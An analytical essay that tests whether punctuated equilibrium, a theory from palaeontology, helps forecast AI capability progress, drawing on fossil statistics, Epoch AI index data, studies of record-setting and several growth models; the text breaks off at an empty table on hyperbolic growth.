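# Does the punctuated equilibrium analogy help predict AI progress and AI policy?

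## What the theory says about species, and how AI development differs

Punctuated equilibrium is a theory from palaeontology that a species stays much the same for most of its existence, and that most change in bodily form comes in short bursts, when a new species splits off from an old one. Palaeontologists call the long stable period stasis and the burst a punctuation. Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed the theory in *Punctuated Equilibria* (1972) to explain why the fossil record holds so few intermediate forms. Political scientists later borrowed it to explain why laws stay nearly unchanged for years and then change a great deal at once. Some writers now apply it to what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do and to the law that governs them.

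A borrowed theory helps a forecaster only if it yields predictions that could turn out wrong. Strange Loop Canon's *Punctuated equilibria theory of progress*, a blog essay that applies the idea to technology, admits that the idea can shrink to the tautology "change happens when things change". The original theory had more content than that because it included a mechanism.

### What Eldredge and Gould proposed

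Eldredge and Gould argued against phyletic gradualism, their name for the view that a whole population changes slowly and evenly into its descendant across its entire range. If this view were right, fossils should form long, finely graded series. They rarely do, and palaeontologists since Darwin had blamed missing layers of rock. Eldredge and Gould objected that this explanation made gradualism almost impossible to refute, because every break in a series was treated as missing evidence.

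They took their alternative from biologists who studied living animals. According to the theory of allopatric speciation, a new species begins as a small population that loses contact with the rest of its kind at the edge of the range. Natural selection is strong there because conditions are unfamiliar, and a new variant can spread quickly through such a small group. Isolation also keeps new traits from being diluted by interbreeding with the main population. Once the two groups can no longer breed with each other, they are separate species. If the new species thrives, it spreads, sometimes back into its ancestor's territory, and from then on it is as unlikely to change as its ancestor was.

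According to the theory, homeostasis keeps large, established populations stable. The development of each individual and the genetic make-up of the population both resist disturbance, and selection favours intermediate forms over extreme ones. Only a small group in an alien environment could escape this stability, through what the biologist Ernst Mayr called a "genetic revolution". Later research did not support the idea of genetic revolutions, and biologists have mostly abandoned it, though other routes to fast change during speciation remain plausible.

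Eldredge's trilobites show how the process would look to a fossil collector. *Phacops rana* lived in the seas of North America in the Middle Devonian, nearly 400 million years ago, and the lenses of its eyes were arranged in vertical rows. The oldest North American populations had 18 rows. In one sample from central New York, at the edge of the range, some animals had 18 rows, some had a shrunken first row and a few lacked it. Later animals from that region all had 17 rows, and this number stayed the same for a long time. The 17-row form then appeared in the shallow seas of the continental interior, replacing 18-row animals that had apparently died out there as the water withdrew. A collector who worked only in the interior would find 18-row animals followed by 17-row animals, with no intermediate forms. That break is real, but it occurred because the 17-row form migrated there after evolving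 elsewhere.

"Sudden" here means sudden on a geological timescale. Species commonly last for millions of years, and one may take several thousand years to split from another. For an animal that breeds once a year, that is several thousand generations, each differing very little from the last. The whole split can fit inside a single thin layer of rock.

### How often fossils show stasis

Eldredge and Gould conceded that there was little hard evidence for either picture, and for decades afterwards reviewers drew opposite conclusions from the same case studies. In 2007 the palaeontologist Gene Hunt tested the question statistically, using 251 series of measurements from 53 fossil lineages. Each series tracked one trait, such as shell size, across 6 to 114 successive samples. He fitted three models to each series. In the stasis model, values scatter around a fixed average. In a random walk, each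 step is as likely to go up as down, and the steps accumulate, so the trait can end up far from where it started. In the directional model, the steps tend to go one way. *The many ways toward punctuated evolution* (Duran-Nebreda, Vidiella and colleagues, 2024) reports that directional change fitted best in only 5 per cent of cases, with the rest split about evenly between stasis and random walks.

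In a larger study, *Simple versus complex models of trait evolution and stasis*, Hunt, Hopkins and Lidgard (2015) fitted models to 709 series and added models with sudden shifts or changes of mode partway through. They found directional change in 13 per cent, partly because their method was better at detecting noisy trends. Stasis throughout fitted 38 per cent. The more complex models did especially well where a series had many samples. Different traits of the same lineage shifted at different times.

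So gradualism had little support, but stasis did not account for a majority of cases. Defenders of the theory dispute that reading. Lieberman and Strotz (2025), in *Punctuated equilibria from 2008 to 2023*, attribute most current challenges to changed definitions of stasis and few to new data. If stasis means little net change over a species' lifetime, much directionless change counts as stasis. That may be a fair reading of Eldredge and Gould, but a pattern whose frequency depends so heavily on its definition gives forecasters a poor base rate. The other half of the theory, that change is concentrated when species split, is still largely untested because few studies have measured change both within and between species on the same family tree.

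### Speciation and AI development compared

The idea soon spread beyond biology. In 1990, Philip Anderson and Michael Tushman described technologies as passing from a breakthrough, through competition between designs, to slow refinement of the winner. The organisation researcher Connie Gersick compared theories of change across six fields in 1991. In 1993, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones applied the pattern to public policy, with limited attention and institutional resistance as its causes. *Approaches to Macroevolution*, a review of large-scale evolution, complains that the name has become a "blanket term" for sudden change of any kind, in any system, and calls for a return to its original meaning. The complaint is reasonable if the name is applied where the original causes are absent, and most of those causes are absent in AI.

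In Eldredge and Gould's theory, small populations invade new environments at random with respect to any long-term trend, much as mutations arise regardless of what the organism needs. AI developers instead choose changes they expect to help, usually test them on a small model, and abandon those that fail. This difference matters most when the current design is good and a better one is quite different. A species can reach the better design only through intermediate forms that are worse adapted, which natural selection eliminates. A laboratory can fund a disappointing approach for years because its researchers have an argument that it will eventually work. Blind variation is therefore a reason for long stasis in species that hardly applies to AI. The reason for bursts partly applies, since researchers can work within one family of methods for a long time and then find another that makes many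 improvements possible at once. But the fact that researchers direct their search is no reason to expect this pattern to be the normal one.

The analogy is weaker for isolation. Isolation protects a new species from interbreeding, which would average its new form with the old one. Engineers who read a rival laboratory's paper, hire its staff or download its published model can take an improvement whole and leave the rest. A useful change in AI therefore doesn't need isolation to become established, and this reason for expecting bursts fails. Isolation also hides the intermediate stages, and this effect carries over to AI fairly well. A company may improve a system step by step in private and release only the result, so outsiders see a sudden jump, as a fossil collector does when a species that evolved elsewhere moves into the area. Some apparent bursts in AI could be arrivals of this sort,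 which could be checked against the developer's internal test results.

Stabilising selection is the deepest difference, and a little mathematics makes it plain. Biologists often model a trait *z* with the equation

d*z* = α(θ − *z*)d*t* + σd*W*

where θ is the best value of the trait in its environment, α is the strength with which selection pulls the trait back towards that value, and the last term is random disturbance. A strong pull gives stasis. With α at zero the trait wanders. With a constant push μd*t* in place of the pull, it climbs, and Duran-Nebreda and colleagues use that version for directional evolution. AI performance looks much more like the last case. No force drags the best systems back to an ideal middling score, and rising investment pushes them on. Progress may still stall, because a method nears its limits or chips run short, but those are obstacles, and money can sometimes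 remove an obstacle. The original reason for stasis does not survive. Nor does the matching reason for bursts, which were escapes from the pull.

Fossils and AI progress are also measured on very different timescales. *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions*, a 2024 study of how rock layers distort the record, puts the time between two neighbouring fossil samples at anything from under a thousand years to over half a million. AI researchers measure in months or years, so a burst has to be far shorter to count. At the resolution of most fossils, the entire history of computing would be one event. But both kinds of record can make steady change look punctuated. Gaps in the rock did so in simulations for a draft of the 2024 paper. In AI, new systems come out at irregular intervals, and progress is usually measured by the capability frontier, meaning the best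 performance any system has reached on a given measure by a given date. The frontier can never fall, so even a field that improves steadily will show flat stretches and steps if its individual results are noisy.

### The same pattern from other causes

None of this proves that AI progress is smooth. The best reply to the whole comparison is that a pattern can recur without the mechanism that first produced it. Eldredge himself makes this argument with Duran-Nebreda and other colleagues. They collect reports of stasis and sudden change in tumours, viruses, languages, birdsong and early states, with different causes in each. They propose calling the step-like pattern "punctuated evolution" and keeping "punctuated equilibrium" for the theory about species. They also warn against using the idea as a metaphor, because they think that would only restart the old quarrels.

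Their model produces stasis and bursts without isolation or a genetic revolution. A variant's chance of being passed on depends on its quality multiplied by how common it already is. If being common is enough of an advantage, slightly better variants appear and die out, and the population stays the same until one appears that is good enough to overcome the disadvantage of being rare. This happens even when every small improvement would be worth having on its merits. The smallest improvement that can succeed grows with the logarithm of the population and shrinks as selection for quality gets stronger.

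Something similar could plausibly hold for technologies whose users prefer what other users already have. It would apply to adoption more than to capability, though, since one laboratory can set a record while everyone else stays with the old system. A sceptic could also test the model by measuring variety within the population, which grows during the quiet spells when the advantage of being common causes the steps, but stays roughly constant when an outside shock or the shape of the problem causes them. The reply therefore succeeds, but whoever uses it gives up the biological reasons for expecting bursts and has to supply others.

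### What an analogy could predict

How much the differences between species and AI development weaken the analogy depends on the forecast. The most modest prediction is that most yearly gains will be close to zero and a few will be enormous. Testing this requires enough years of data, but not knowledge of the cause. Gains that cluster around a steady average would count against it.

Predicting when the next burst will come is far more ambitious, and the fossil theory does not help with it. Duran-Nebreda and colleagues list the timing of the burst among the things that become unpredictable when outside causes are involved.

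The claim that a burst is due after a long quiet spell is common, but it needs evidence beyond the pattern of lulls and bursts, because that pattern can arise whether the chance of a burst stays constant, rises or falls during the wait. If bursts occur independently of one another and come once in five years on average, the chance of one in the next twelve months is about 18 per cent, whether the last came one year ago or ten. The chance rises with the wait if pressure builds up during the quiet spell, and falls if the quiet means that a field is running out of ideas. Fossil theory gives no reason to think an unchanged species is overdue for change, and the nearest evidence from living animals leans mildly against the idea. *General statistical model shows that macroevolutionary patterns and processes are consistent with Darwinian gradualism*, a 2022 study of mammals, found that directional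 changes accumulated in proportion to the number of lineages, at about one for every eight. That suggests change depends more on opportunity than on elapsed time, though the study did not test the effect of waiting directly.

Finally, the analogy could help predict which conditions bring on a burst. For species, these are a small population, isolation and an unfamiliar environment. This would be the most useful prediction for a government, which could watch for the conditions, but it is also the one weakened most because the mechanism doesn't carry over from species to AI. Anyone making this prediction about AI would have to identify the equivalent of the isolated population before the burst happens.

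### Jumps and trend breaks

Testing any of these predictions requires recognising a burst, and two different kinds of event can look like a burst. A jump is a sudden rise in level above what the earlier trend implied. A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress, with no sudden rise in level. In the invented scores below, the best system gains 10 points a year until year 3 in every row except the last, where its score stays flat.

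| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Jump in year 4 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Trend break after year 3 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Punctuation in year 4 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

After the jump, the score stays 20 points above the old trend and progress returns to 10 points a year. After the trend break, the score rises 20 points a year, so its gap above the old trend widens from 10 to 20 to 30 points. Both scores are 80 in year 5, so someone who looks only at that year cannot tell which change has happened. The forecasts for year 6 differ by 10 points, however, and the difference grows every year after that. Neither row is a punctuation in the strict sense, which requires stasis before and after the rise, as in the bottom row.

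## The case that AI capability advances in bursts

AI researchers have several times switched from one way of building systems to another within a few years, and the older method has seldom regained the lead. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) builds the most ambitious version of the burst theory on this history, which it divides into five eras. The founding period ran from 1943 to 1956. Programs made of hand-written rules then dominated until 1986, followed by statistical methods that learn from data until 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network that recognised images, opened an era of deep networks. The current era began in 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. The paper splits this era into four epochs, the latest of which began in September 2024 with o1, an OpenAI "reasoning"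 model that works through a problem at length before it answers.

If AI develops this way, forecasts that extend the current trend will be roughly right in most years but badly wrong in the few that matter most. But stasis in this scheme means that one method stays dominant, even if performance keeps climbing. Baciak and colleagues name no measured quantity that stayed flat from 2012 to 2017, for instance, and in those years the program AlphaGo overtook the best human Go players. They also concede that their scheme is retrospective and that its boundaries involve judgement. Because it divides the past into eras, no later event could refute it.

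### A threshold without a value

Their definition of a punctuation looks easier to test. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of all AI use that goes to system *i* in a given setting. The entropy of the mix is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

which is zero when one system has the whole market and highest when use is spread evenly. A punctuation occurs when *H* rises faster than some critical rate. This could fail as an account of events if someone fixed the critical rate first and then collected the usage data. Baciak and colleagues do neither. They give the rate no value and leave calibration to future work, yet they state that two events far exceeded it: the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the release of R1, a cheap reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in January 2025. For R1 the most dramatic figure they cite is the $589 billion that the chipmaker Nvidia lost in market value in one day, and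 share prices do not enter into *H*.

The formula also misses some revolutions. If ten systems each have a tenth of the market, *H* is 2.3. If a new product then takes 90 per cent and the old ones share the rest equally, *H* rises slightly while the newcomer is small and then falls to about 0.56. A definition that counts only rises would miss nearly all of this, even though one product taking over most of the market is a very sudden change.

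The releases of ChatGPT and R1 also did little to advance the capability frontier. They were bursts of adoption or of falling prices. Baciak and colleagues themselves describe ChatGPT as a new way of packaging an existing kind of model, and R1 matched o1 on several tests at far lower cost.

They forecast that the next epoch will arrive in about 2026 to 2030, a date they mark with a question mark, and that AI systems will then make discoveries and improve themselves without human direction. The theory supplies neither this date nor the critical rate, and the forecast rests on a checklist. By March 2026 they considered five necessary conditions largely met, including coding agents that work for hours unaided, and two further conditions not met at all: systems that redesign themselves in a closed loop, and systems that choose their own objectives. The list is useful, and observers can check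 each item, but it does not depend on the theory of punctuated equilibrium.

Baciak and colleagues make one argument from the pattern itself, that the transitions are speeding up. They say the interval from GPT-3 in 2020 to o1 in 2024 was less than half the interval from AlexNet to the transformer, but the first was about four years and the second about five. Their completed eras lasted 13, 30, 26 and 5 years, and the current one has already lasted nine.

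Their most testable prediction is that the next transition will come from a well-coordinated system of specialised models, not a larger single model. Testing it requires agreement on what counts as the next transition. The prediction, however, follows from a separate formula for how institutions value AI, in which trust falls as models grow. The only burst whose timing they can predict from the calendar is a wave of Chinese releases around the Lunar New Year, which companies plan in advance.

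### The acceleration of 2024

Baciak and colleagues' best evidence comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines results from dozens of tests into a single scale. The index estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so it can compare models that took different tests. By convention, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Ho and colleagues explain the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). On their original scale, the frontier's yearly gain rose from 0.352 to 0.689 in April 2024, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold for an acceleration.

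Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that capabilities rose by 8.3 index points a year before 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 a year afterwards. The estimate is rough because it depends on only 17 record-setting models. The 90 per cent range is 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date.

This pattern has neither stasis nor a jump, although Baciak and colleagues call it exactly what punctuated equilibrium predicts. Eight points a year is not stasis, since that rate would have carried AI from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 in about two and a half years. A steeper slope is a trend break rather than a jump, and Epoch AI could not have found a jump in this analysis because it forced the two lines to meet at the break. Epoch AI also did not test a smooth exponential curve, on which progress speeds up continuously and there is no break.

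The timing is also awkward, because the break comes in April, five months before o1, which opens the latest epoch in the scheme. Baciak and colleagues treat the April break as a precursor, like the fluctuations that precede a phase transition (an abrupt change in a physical system when a smoothly varying input crosses a threshold). They would presumably have counted a break in September as support too, so the April date gives their theory little support.

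The individual scores support the case for bursts better than the fitted lines do. In the data behind Epoch AI's analysis, GPT-3.5 led with 118.6 points from March 2022 until GPT-4 arrived a year later with 125.8. GPT-4 then led for almost another year, until Claude 3 Opus passed it with 126.6. The slope of 8 points a year therefore averages over two nearly flat years with a rise of seven points between them, which looks like stasis and punctuation. This pattern may partly be an illusion, because the uncertainty range for GPT-4's score alone runs from 115 to 133, and irregular releases also add flat stretches.

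No later model has led for as long as GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times after February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides stronger evidence for a jump. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the results up to a given date, scored each on how well it predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process. On three of four measures, the best predictor was a pair of separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The lines did not have to meet, so they could capture a jump. They showed a one-off rise with reasoning models, followed by a trend two to three times as steep.

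On the fourth measure, a set of unusual coding tasks with only five attempts each, a single straight line did best, though the data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and AI labs have concentrated their training. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures. The jump is therefore plausible for programming and mathematics but uncertain for AI in general.

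The jump was also fairly small. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI finds a trend of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, their trend line was at about 137.3 and the other at about 132.7. The gap of nearly 5 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate, or four months at the new one. From then until June 2026, the frontier rose by a further 26 points in close to a straight line. Most of the change therefore came in the steady climb after the jump, whereas in the fossil pattern most change occurs during the burst.

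### Why records come in clusters

A few years of language models contain too few events to show whether bursts are typical. For *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) collected 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks in nine fields. The collection includes 385 AI tasks and 10,439 algorithms from Papers with Code, a website that recorded results on AI tests. The other data range from superconductors and protein structures to Formula 1 racing and an experiment in which chains of volunteers took turns improving a wheel. Every solution has a score, so Yin and Wang could identify the ones that set records. They found three regularities in all nine fields.

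The waits between records are fat-tailed, so extreme waits are much more common than in a bell curve with the same spread. Most attempts fall within a few long waits between records.

Records also accumulate at a pace between the predictions of two simple models. If every attempt were an independent random draw, the *n*th would set a record with probability 1/*n*, and 1,000 attempts would yield only seven or eight records. If every attempt had the same fixed chance of setting a record, ten times as many attempts would yield ten times as many records.

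Finally, records cluster. The longer a task has gone without a new record, the longer the next one usually takes. Early luck therefore persists, and two tasks in the same field can end up with very different numbers of records.

Yin and Wang explain this with a simple model. A solution consists of many components, each with its own score, and overall performance is a weighted sum of those scores. An innovator can either make a radical reset, which replaces every component with a new random one, or refine the best existing solution by replacing one component at random. Once a refinement sets a record, the next refinement replaces a different component.

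That last rule makes successes cluster. A component that nobody has worked on is usually mediocre, so the first few attempts have a good chance of improving it, and each success moves the search to another neglected component. During a drought, many attempts to improve the current component have failed, probably because it is already very good.

The same reasoning gives the waiting time. Suppose a field has made *n* attempts in total, *Q* of them since the last record. Among *n* + *w* random draws, each is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the next *w* draws all fail to beat the first *n* is *n*/(*n* + *w*). That covers radical resets. For refinements of the current component, *Q* takes the place of *n*. No record appears only if both kinds of attempt fail, so the two chances are multiplied:

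P(*W* ≥ *w*) ≈ 1/(*w*/*n* + 1) × 1/(*w*/*Q* + 1)

Here *W* is the number of further attempts until the next record. With *n* = 1,000 and *w* = 10, the first factor is 0.99. If the last record came 10 attempts ago, the second factor is one half, and the chance of a record within about 10 more attempts is close to 50 per cent. If it came 100 attempts ago, the second factor is 0.91 and the chance drops to about 10 per cent.

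| Attempts since the last record | Chance of a record within about 10 more | Further attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 10 |
| 30 | 26% | 28 |
| 100 | 10% | 84 |
| 300 | 4% | 200 |

The longer a task has gone without a new record, therefore, the longer the next one is likely to take, so a forecaster should lower the odds as the wait goes on and never treat a breakthrough as "overdue". This holds even if the model is wrong about the cause. A mix of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant chance of a record, would produce a similar correlation, because a long wait would suggest that the task was hard.

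This formula measures time in attempts rather than years. After 100 attempts without a record, a field that makes 50 attempts a year needs about 20 months to reach an even chance of one, while a field that makes 200 a year needs about five. Investment in AI has grown quickly, so a forecaster can learn little from a quiet year without knowing how many serious attempts were made in it.

This research provides limited evidence about AI. The AI tasks supply about 0.15 per cent of the solutions, while 85 per cent come from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. Each AI task has 27 algorithms on average, which leaves little room for a long run without a record, and the model's formulas are most accurate when there are many attempts. Yin and Wang also count records of any size, so their results describe when records are set and would be the same if every record were a tiny improvement. Showing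 that most of the *gain* comes in bursts requires other evidence.

The model can fit the data without radical breakthroughs, because its main predictions hold for any share of refinements above zero, including 100 per cent. Yin and Wang regard the interplay of resets and refinements as the driver of progress, but a good fit to these regularities cannot show that resets play a part. Most records in the model come from runs of small refinements, so its bursts are quite unlike a change of era.

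Its more useful predictions concern access to the best solution. In one series of programming contests, participants set about 2.3 times as many records when they could see the leading entry as when they could not. In closed data-science competitions, the record holder kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/*n*. Isolation slows progress in these contests for everyone except the leader, whereas in the fossil theory it helps a new form become established.

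Yin and Wang suggest that the same should hold for AI companies that keep their best models closed. The data mildly support this, since OpenAI set ten of the thirteen records that Epoch AI lists for reasoning models from September 2024 to June 2026. But OpenAI also had a lot of money and released models often, which would produce the same lead even if seeing the frontier first gave it no advantage.

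### A forecasting test on electronic components

Clusters are more useful to a forecaster if something warns of the next one. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, looked for such warnings in 1.74 million catalogue records of electronic components. They began with 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each, they tracked a yearly benchmark close to the best product on sale and counted an advance whenever it rose more than about 26 per cent above its previous high. Of 63 episodes of advance, 49 (77.8 per cent) lasted a single year. When they followed an advance for three years, on average 79 per cent of the total improvement came in the first year.

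These figures are less striking than they sound. Every three-year window starts with a large gain, so we should expect the first share to be large. If each year had an independent 22 per cent chance of an advance, 78 per cent of episodes would last one year. In the wider set of 204 capabilities that M'Hamdi and Jeong used for forecasting, advances occurred in 11 per cent of the observations, so chance alone would make 89 per cent of episodes last one year. That pattern still has long quiet periods and occasional large gains, but one year's result doesn't help a forecaster predict the next. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that their measure itself creates steps, and that showing a real punctuated mechanism would require comparisons with smooth progress and with rare random events.

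They then tested whether the state of the market could predict an advance. One model used four facts about the frontier's history, such as how recently it had moved. A second added twenty indicators, including competition between manufacturers, the number of products on sale and how fast the closest challenger was catching up. To forecast each year from 2005 to 2023, they trained both models only on data from earlier years.

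The extra indicators made the forecasts worse in 15 of the 19 years. On average, they lowered the model's chance of ranking a case with an advance above a case without one by about four percentage points. They also made the model overconfident. When it predicted a 30 to 40 per cent chance of an advance, one occurred 10 per cent of the time.

The time since the last advance was little help in predicting the next one either. Advances became slightly less likely as the wait lengthened, which matches the direction Yin and Wang found, but the effect was indistinguishable from chance once M'Hamdi and Jeong allowed for slow changes in the overall rate. Again, there was no sign that a long wait made an advance more likely.

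This applies only partly to AI. A manufacturer may have to redesign and retest a product before it can use a better component, which gives suppliers a reason to hold back improvements that few customers would adopt. AI customers can often switch models much more easily. The twenty indicators also described what was on sale, whereas an AI forecaster can look at planned spending on computing power or results from small trial models, which are more direct evidence of what the next system will do. So the test does not show that bursts in AI are unpredictable.

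The same statistical problem applies to AI, and is worse there. M'Hamdi and Jeong had 270 advances to work with, and using twenty plausible indicators still did harm. Baciak and colleagues list eight conditions for the next epoch, but they count only seven earlier changes of era or epoch in AI to check them against.

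## The case for other growth models, and how to tell them apart

AI has a short history, so a forecaster can begin by asking how often technologies with longer histories jump. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) By that measure, the best chess programs jumped by a little over five years in 2007, and the rise that came with reasoning models in 2024 was worth about nine months. AI Impacts had confirmed only about five jumps of more than ten years in any technology, and found no convincing argument that AI would have more. Large jumps are rare even though the measure makes bursts after a lull look larger, since the slower the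 earlier progress, the more years any gain is worth.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that when a technology attracts thousands of researchers, they split the work into many subproblems, which smooths overall progress. If the subproblems depend on one another, a breakthrough in one leaves the rest as bottlenecks. If they are alternatives, their gains add up, and the total of many partly independent gains varies proportionally less than each gain does. With 100 equally important and fully independent subproblems, the random variation in the average is a tenth of the variation in each. AI researchers share chips, staff and ideas, so the real smoothing must be weaker.

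Shah and colleagues concede that a large enough paradigm shift could be an exception to the base rate, because it would replace the whole set of subproblems. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* compares guns, aircraft and nuclear weapons. Early guns were in many ways worse than crossbows, and they improved over centuries. Aircraft arrived suddenly because so few people were working on flight that the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in a row. Nuclear weapons arrived suddenly even though the effort to build them was enormous, because a chain reaction does not happen at all until every part works. AI has too many researchers to resemble early aviation, so the case for a large jump depends on finding an ability that resembles a chain reaction.

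In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) expects many sudden new abilities. Programming and image generation were missing from a 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, and scores near zero give forecasters no trend to extrapolate. He therefore starts from the human brain. Suppose AI developers have used 10³⁰ computing operations so far, and finding algorithms as good as the brain's would take at most 10⁴⁵. If success is equally likely in each tenfold step between those limits, and the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of success by then is 3 in 15, or 20 per cent. Erdil halves this for doubts about the model, then argues that the probability should be well above 10 per cent because engineers have shortcuts that evolution lacked. His method can estimate the probability of a burst before it happens, though the estimate depends heavily on the upper limit.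 Lowering that limit to 10⁴⁰ would raise the initial estimate from 20 to 30 per cent.

The base rate is therefore a good reason to doubt a large jump in AI as a whole, but a weaker reason to doubt sudden gains in particular abilities. It doesn't show the shape of progress between jumps, which forecasters describe with several growth models.

### S-curves

An S-curve is growth that starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off at a ceiling. Its usual formula is

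*x*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + exp(−*r*(*t* − *m*)))

where *K* is the ceiling, *r* is the early growth rate and *m* is the date at which growth reaches half the ceiling. The model predicts that any single method will run out of room.

The S-curve's weakness is that nobody can estimate its ceiling until growth slows. Long before the midpoint, *m*, the curve is almost exponential, so a high ceiling with a late midpoint looks the same as a low ceiling with an early one. At a score of 1, a curve with a ceiling of 100 grows at 99 per cent of *r*, and one with a ceiling of 1,000 grows at 99.9 per cent. No test of AI is precise enough to detect the difference. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rejects S-curves for its own data partly for this reason in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

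AI developers also move from one method to another, and each method may follow its own S-curve. A curve takes about 4.4/*r* years to climb from 10 to 90 per cent of its ceiling, or 2.2 years if *r* is 2. At that rate, total progress looks smooth if a new method takes off every six months and like a staircase if one takes off every six years. Stacked S-curves can therefore look like punctuated equilibrium, so a forecaster who uses them needs to know how often new methods arrive.

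Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, adds a reason why the step after a long plateau might be especially high. Chips keep getting cheaper during the plateau, and the next successful method can use all the extra computing power at once. This predicts the size of a burst but not its date, and there has been no long plateau since 2024 on which to test it. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power and can no longer grow faster than the rest of that spending.

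### Phase transitions and "emergent" abilities

If the input that drives a phase transition is computing power, *C*, a simple formula for the chance that a model succeeds at a task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*C*₀/*C*)ᵏ)

where *C*₀ is the threshold and *k* sets the sharpness of the change. With *k* = 1, going from half the threshold to twice the threshold raises the success rate from 33 to 67 per cent. With *k* = 10, it raises the rate from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent. That fourfold increase takes a year if computing power quadruples annually, and six months if it grows sixteenfold. The threshold is a quantity of computing power, so the model gives no date without a forecast of the input. Shah and colleagues rely on this distinction in their safety planning. They assume that general capabilities will not jump relative to computing power, data and research effort, but they allow for extremely fast progress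 by the calendar.

The model's main difficulty is that researchers have usually learned where a threshold lies only by crossing it. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which large language models had but small ones lacked, and which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small models' results. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that most of these jumps came from the scoring method. Suppose a language model gets credit for a ten-step task only if every step is right. If it gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, it completes the task 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰ is about 0.11). At 90 per cent reliability per step, it completes the task 35 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, it does so 90 per cent of the time. The score therefore rises sharply while the reliability of each step improves gradually.

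Shah and colleagues accept much of this reply but point out its limits. Someone who needs the whole task done cares about the 11 and 90 per cent success rates, and researchers may look for a smoother measure only after they have seen the jump. Shah and colleagues also searched for cases in which a model went from chance to above 90 per cent in one step, and found only a few. In their two main examples, the later model was trained with roughly ten times as much computing power or more. With a gap that large between models, a gradual change could easily look sudden. Sudden gains on single tasks are therefore real for users but poor evidence for a general threshold.

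More recent work raises the same problem for broader measures. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes successfully half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. So raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A developer making steady progress would appear to have a burst of progress while its systems' time horizons crossed the 2-to-30-minute range.

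Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that no scale of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer's scale does. If he is right, the claim that most change came in a burst can be true on one scale and false on another. Forecasters can still record which system was better and when it arrived, but those facts alone cannot show that progress was punctuated.

### Scaling laws

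A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's error as a smooth function of computing power, data or size. For computing power it has the form

error = *E* + *A* × *C*⁻ᵅ

*E* is the error that no amount of computing power removes, and *A* and α are constants fitted to smaller models. If α is 0.1, each tenfold increase in *C* removes about a fifth of the avoidable error. A tenfold increase takes 1.4 years if computing power grows fivefold annually, and 3.3 years if it doubles annually. The law can therefore predict a date only when combined with a forecast of spending and chip supply, and a sudden rush of investment would produce a burst of progress even if the formula still held.

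Scaling laws have the best record of predicting results from small trials. Shah and colleagues cite work that predicted the average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computing power. But a new design can have different constants, as transformers did when they replaced an older kind of network, and this change can't be predicted from the old fit.

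Lower error does not always bring a matching gain in ability either. OpenAI's perplexity figures, which measure how poorly a model predicts text, recently broke from their trend, but two broad capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use longer output. This fits poorly with the view that progress comes in bursts, because a general advance should appear in all three measures.

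### Hyperbolic growth

Hyperbolic growth is growth whose percentage rate rises with the level already reached. Its formula is

d*x*/d*t* = *ax*¹⁺ᵇ

When *b* = 0, growth is exponential. When *b* is above zero, *x* becomes infinite after 1/(*abx*₀ᵇ) years, where *x*₀ is the starting level. For example, if capability starts at 1 and initially grows at 50 per cent a year (*a* = 0.5), and *b* = 0.5, then *x* becomes infinite after four years.

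| Years from the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
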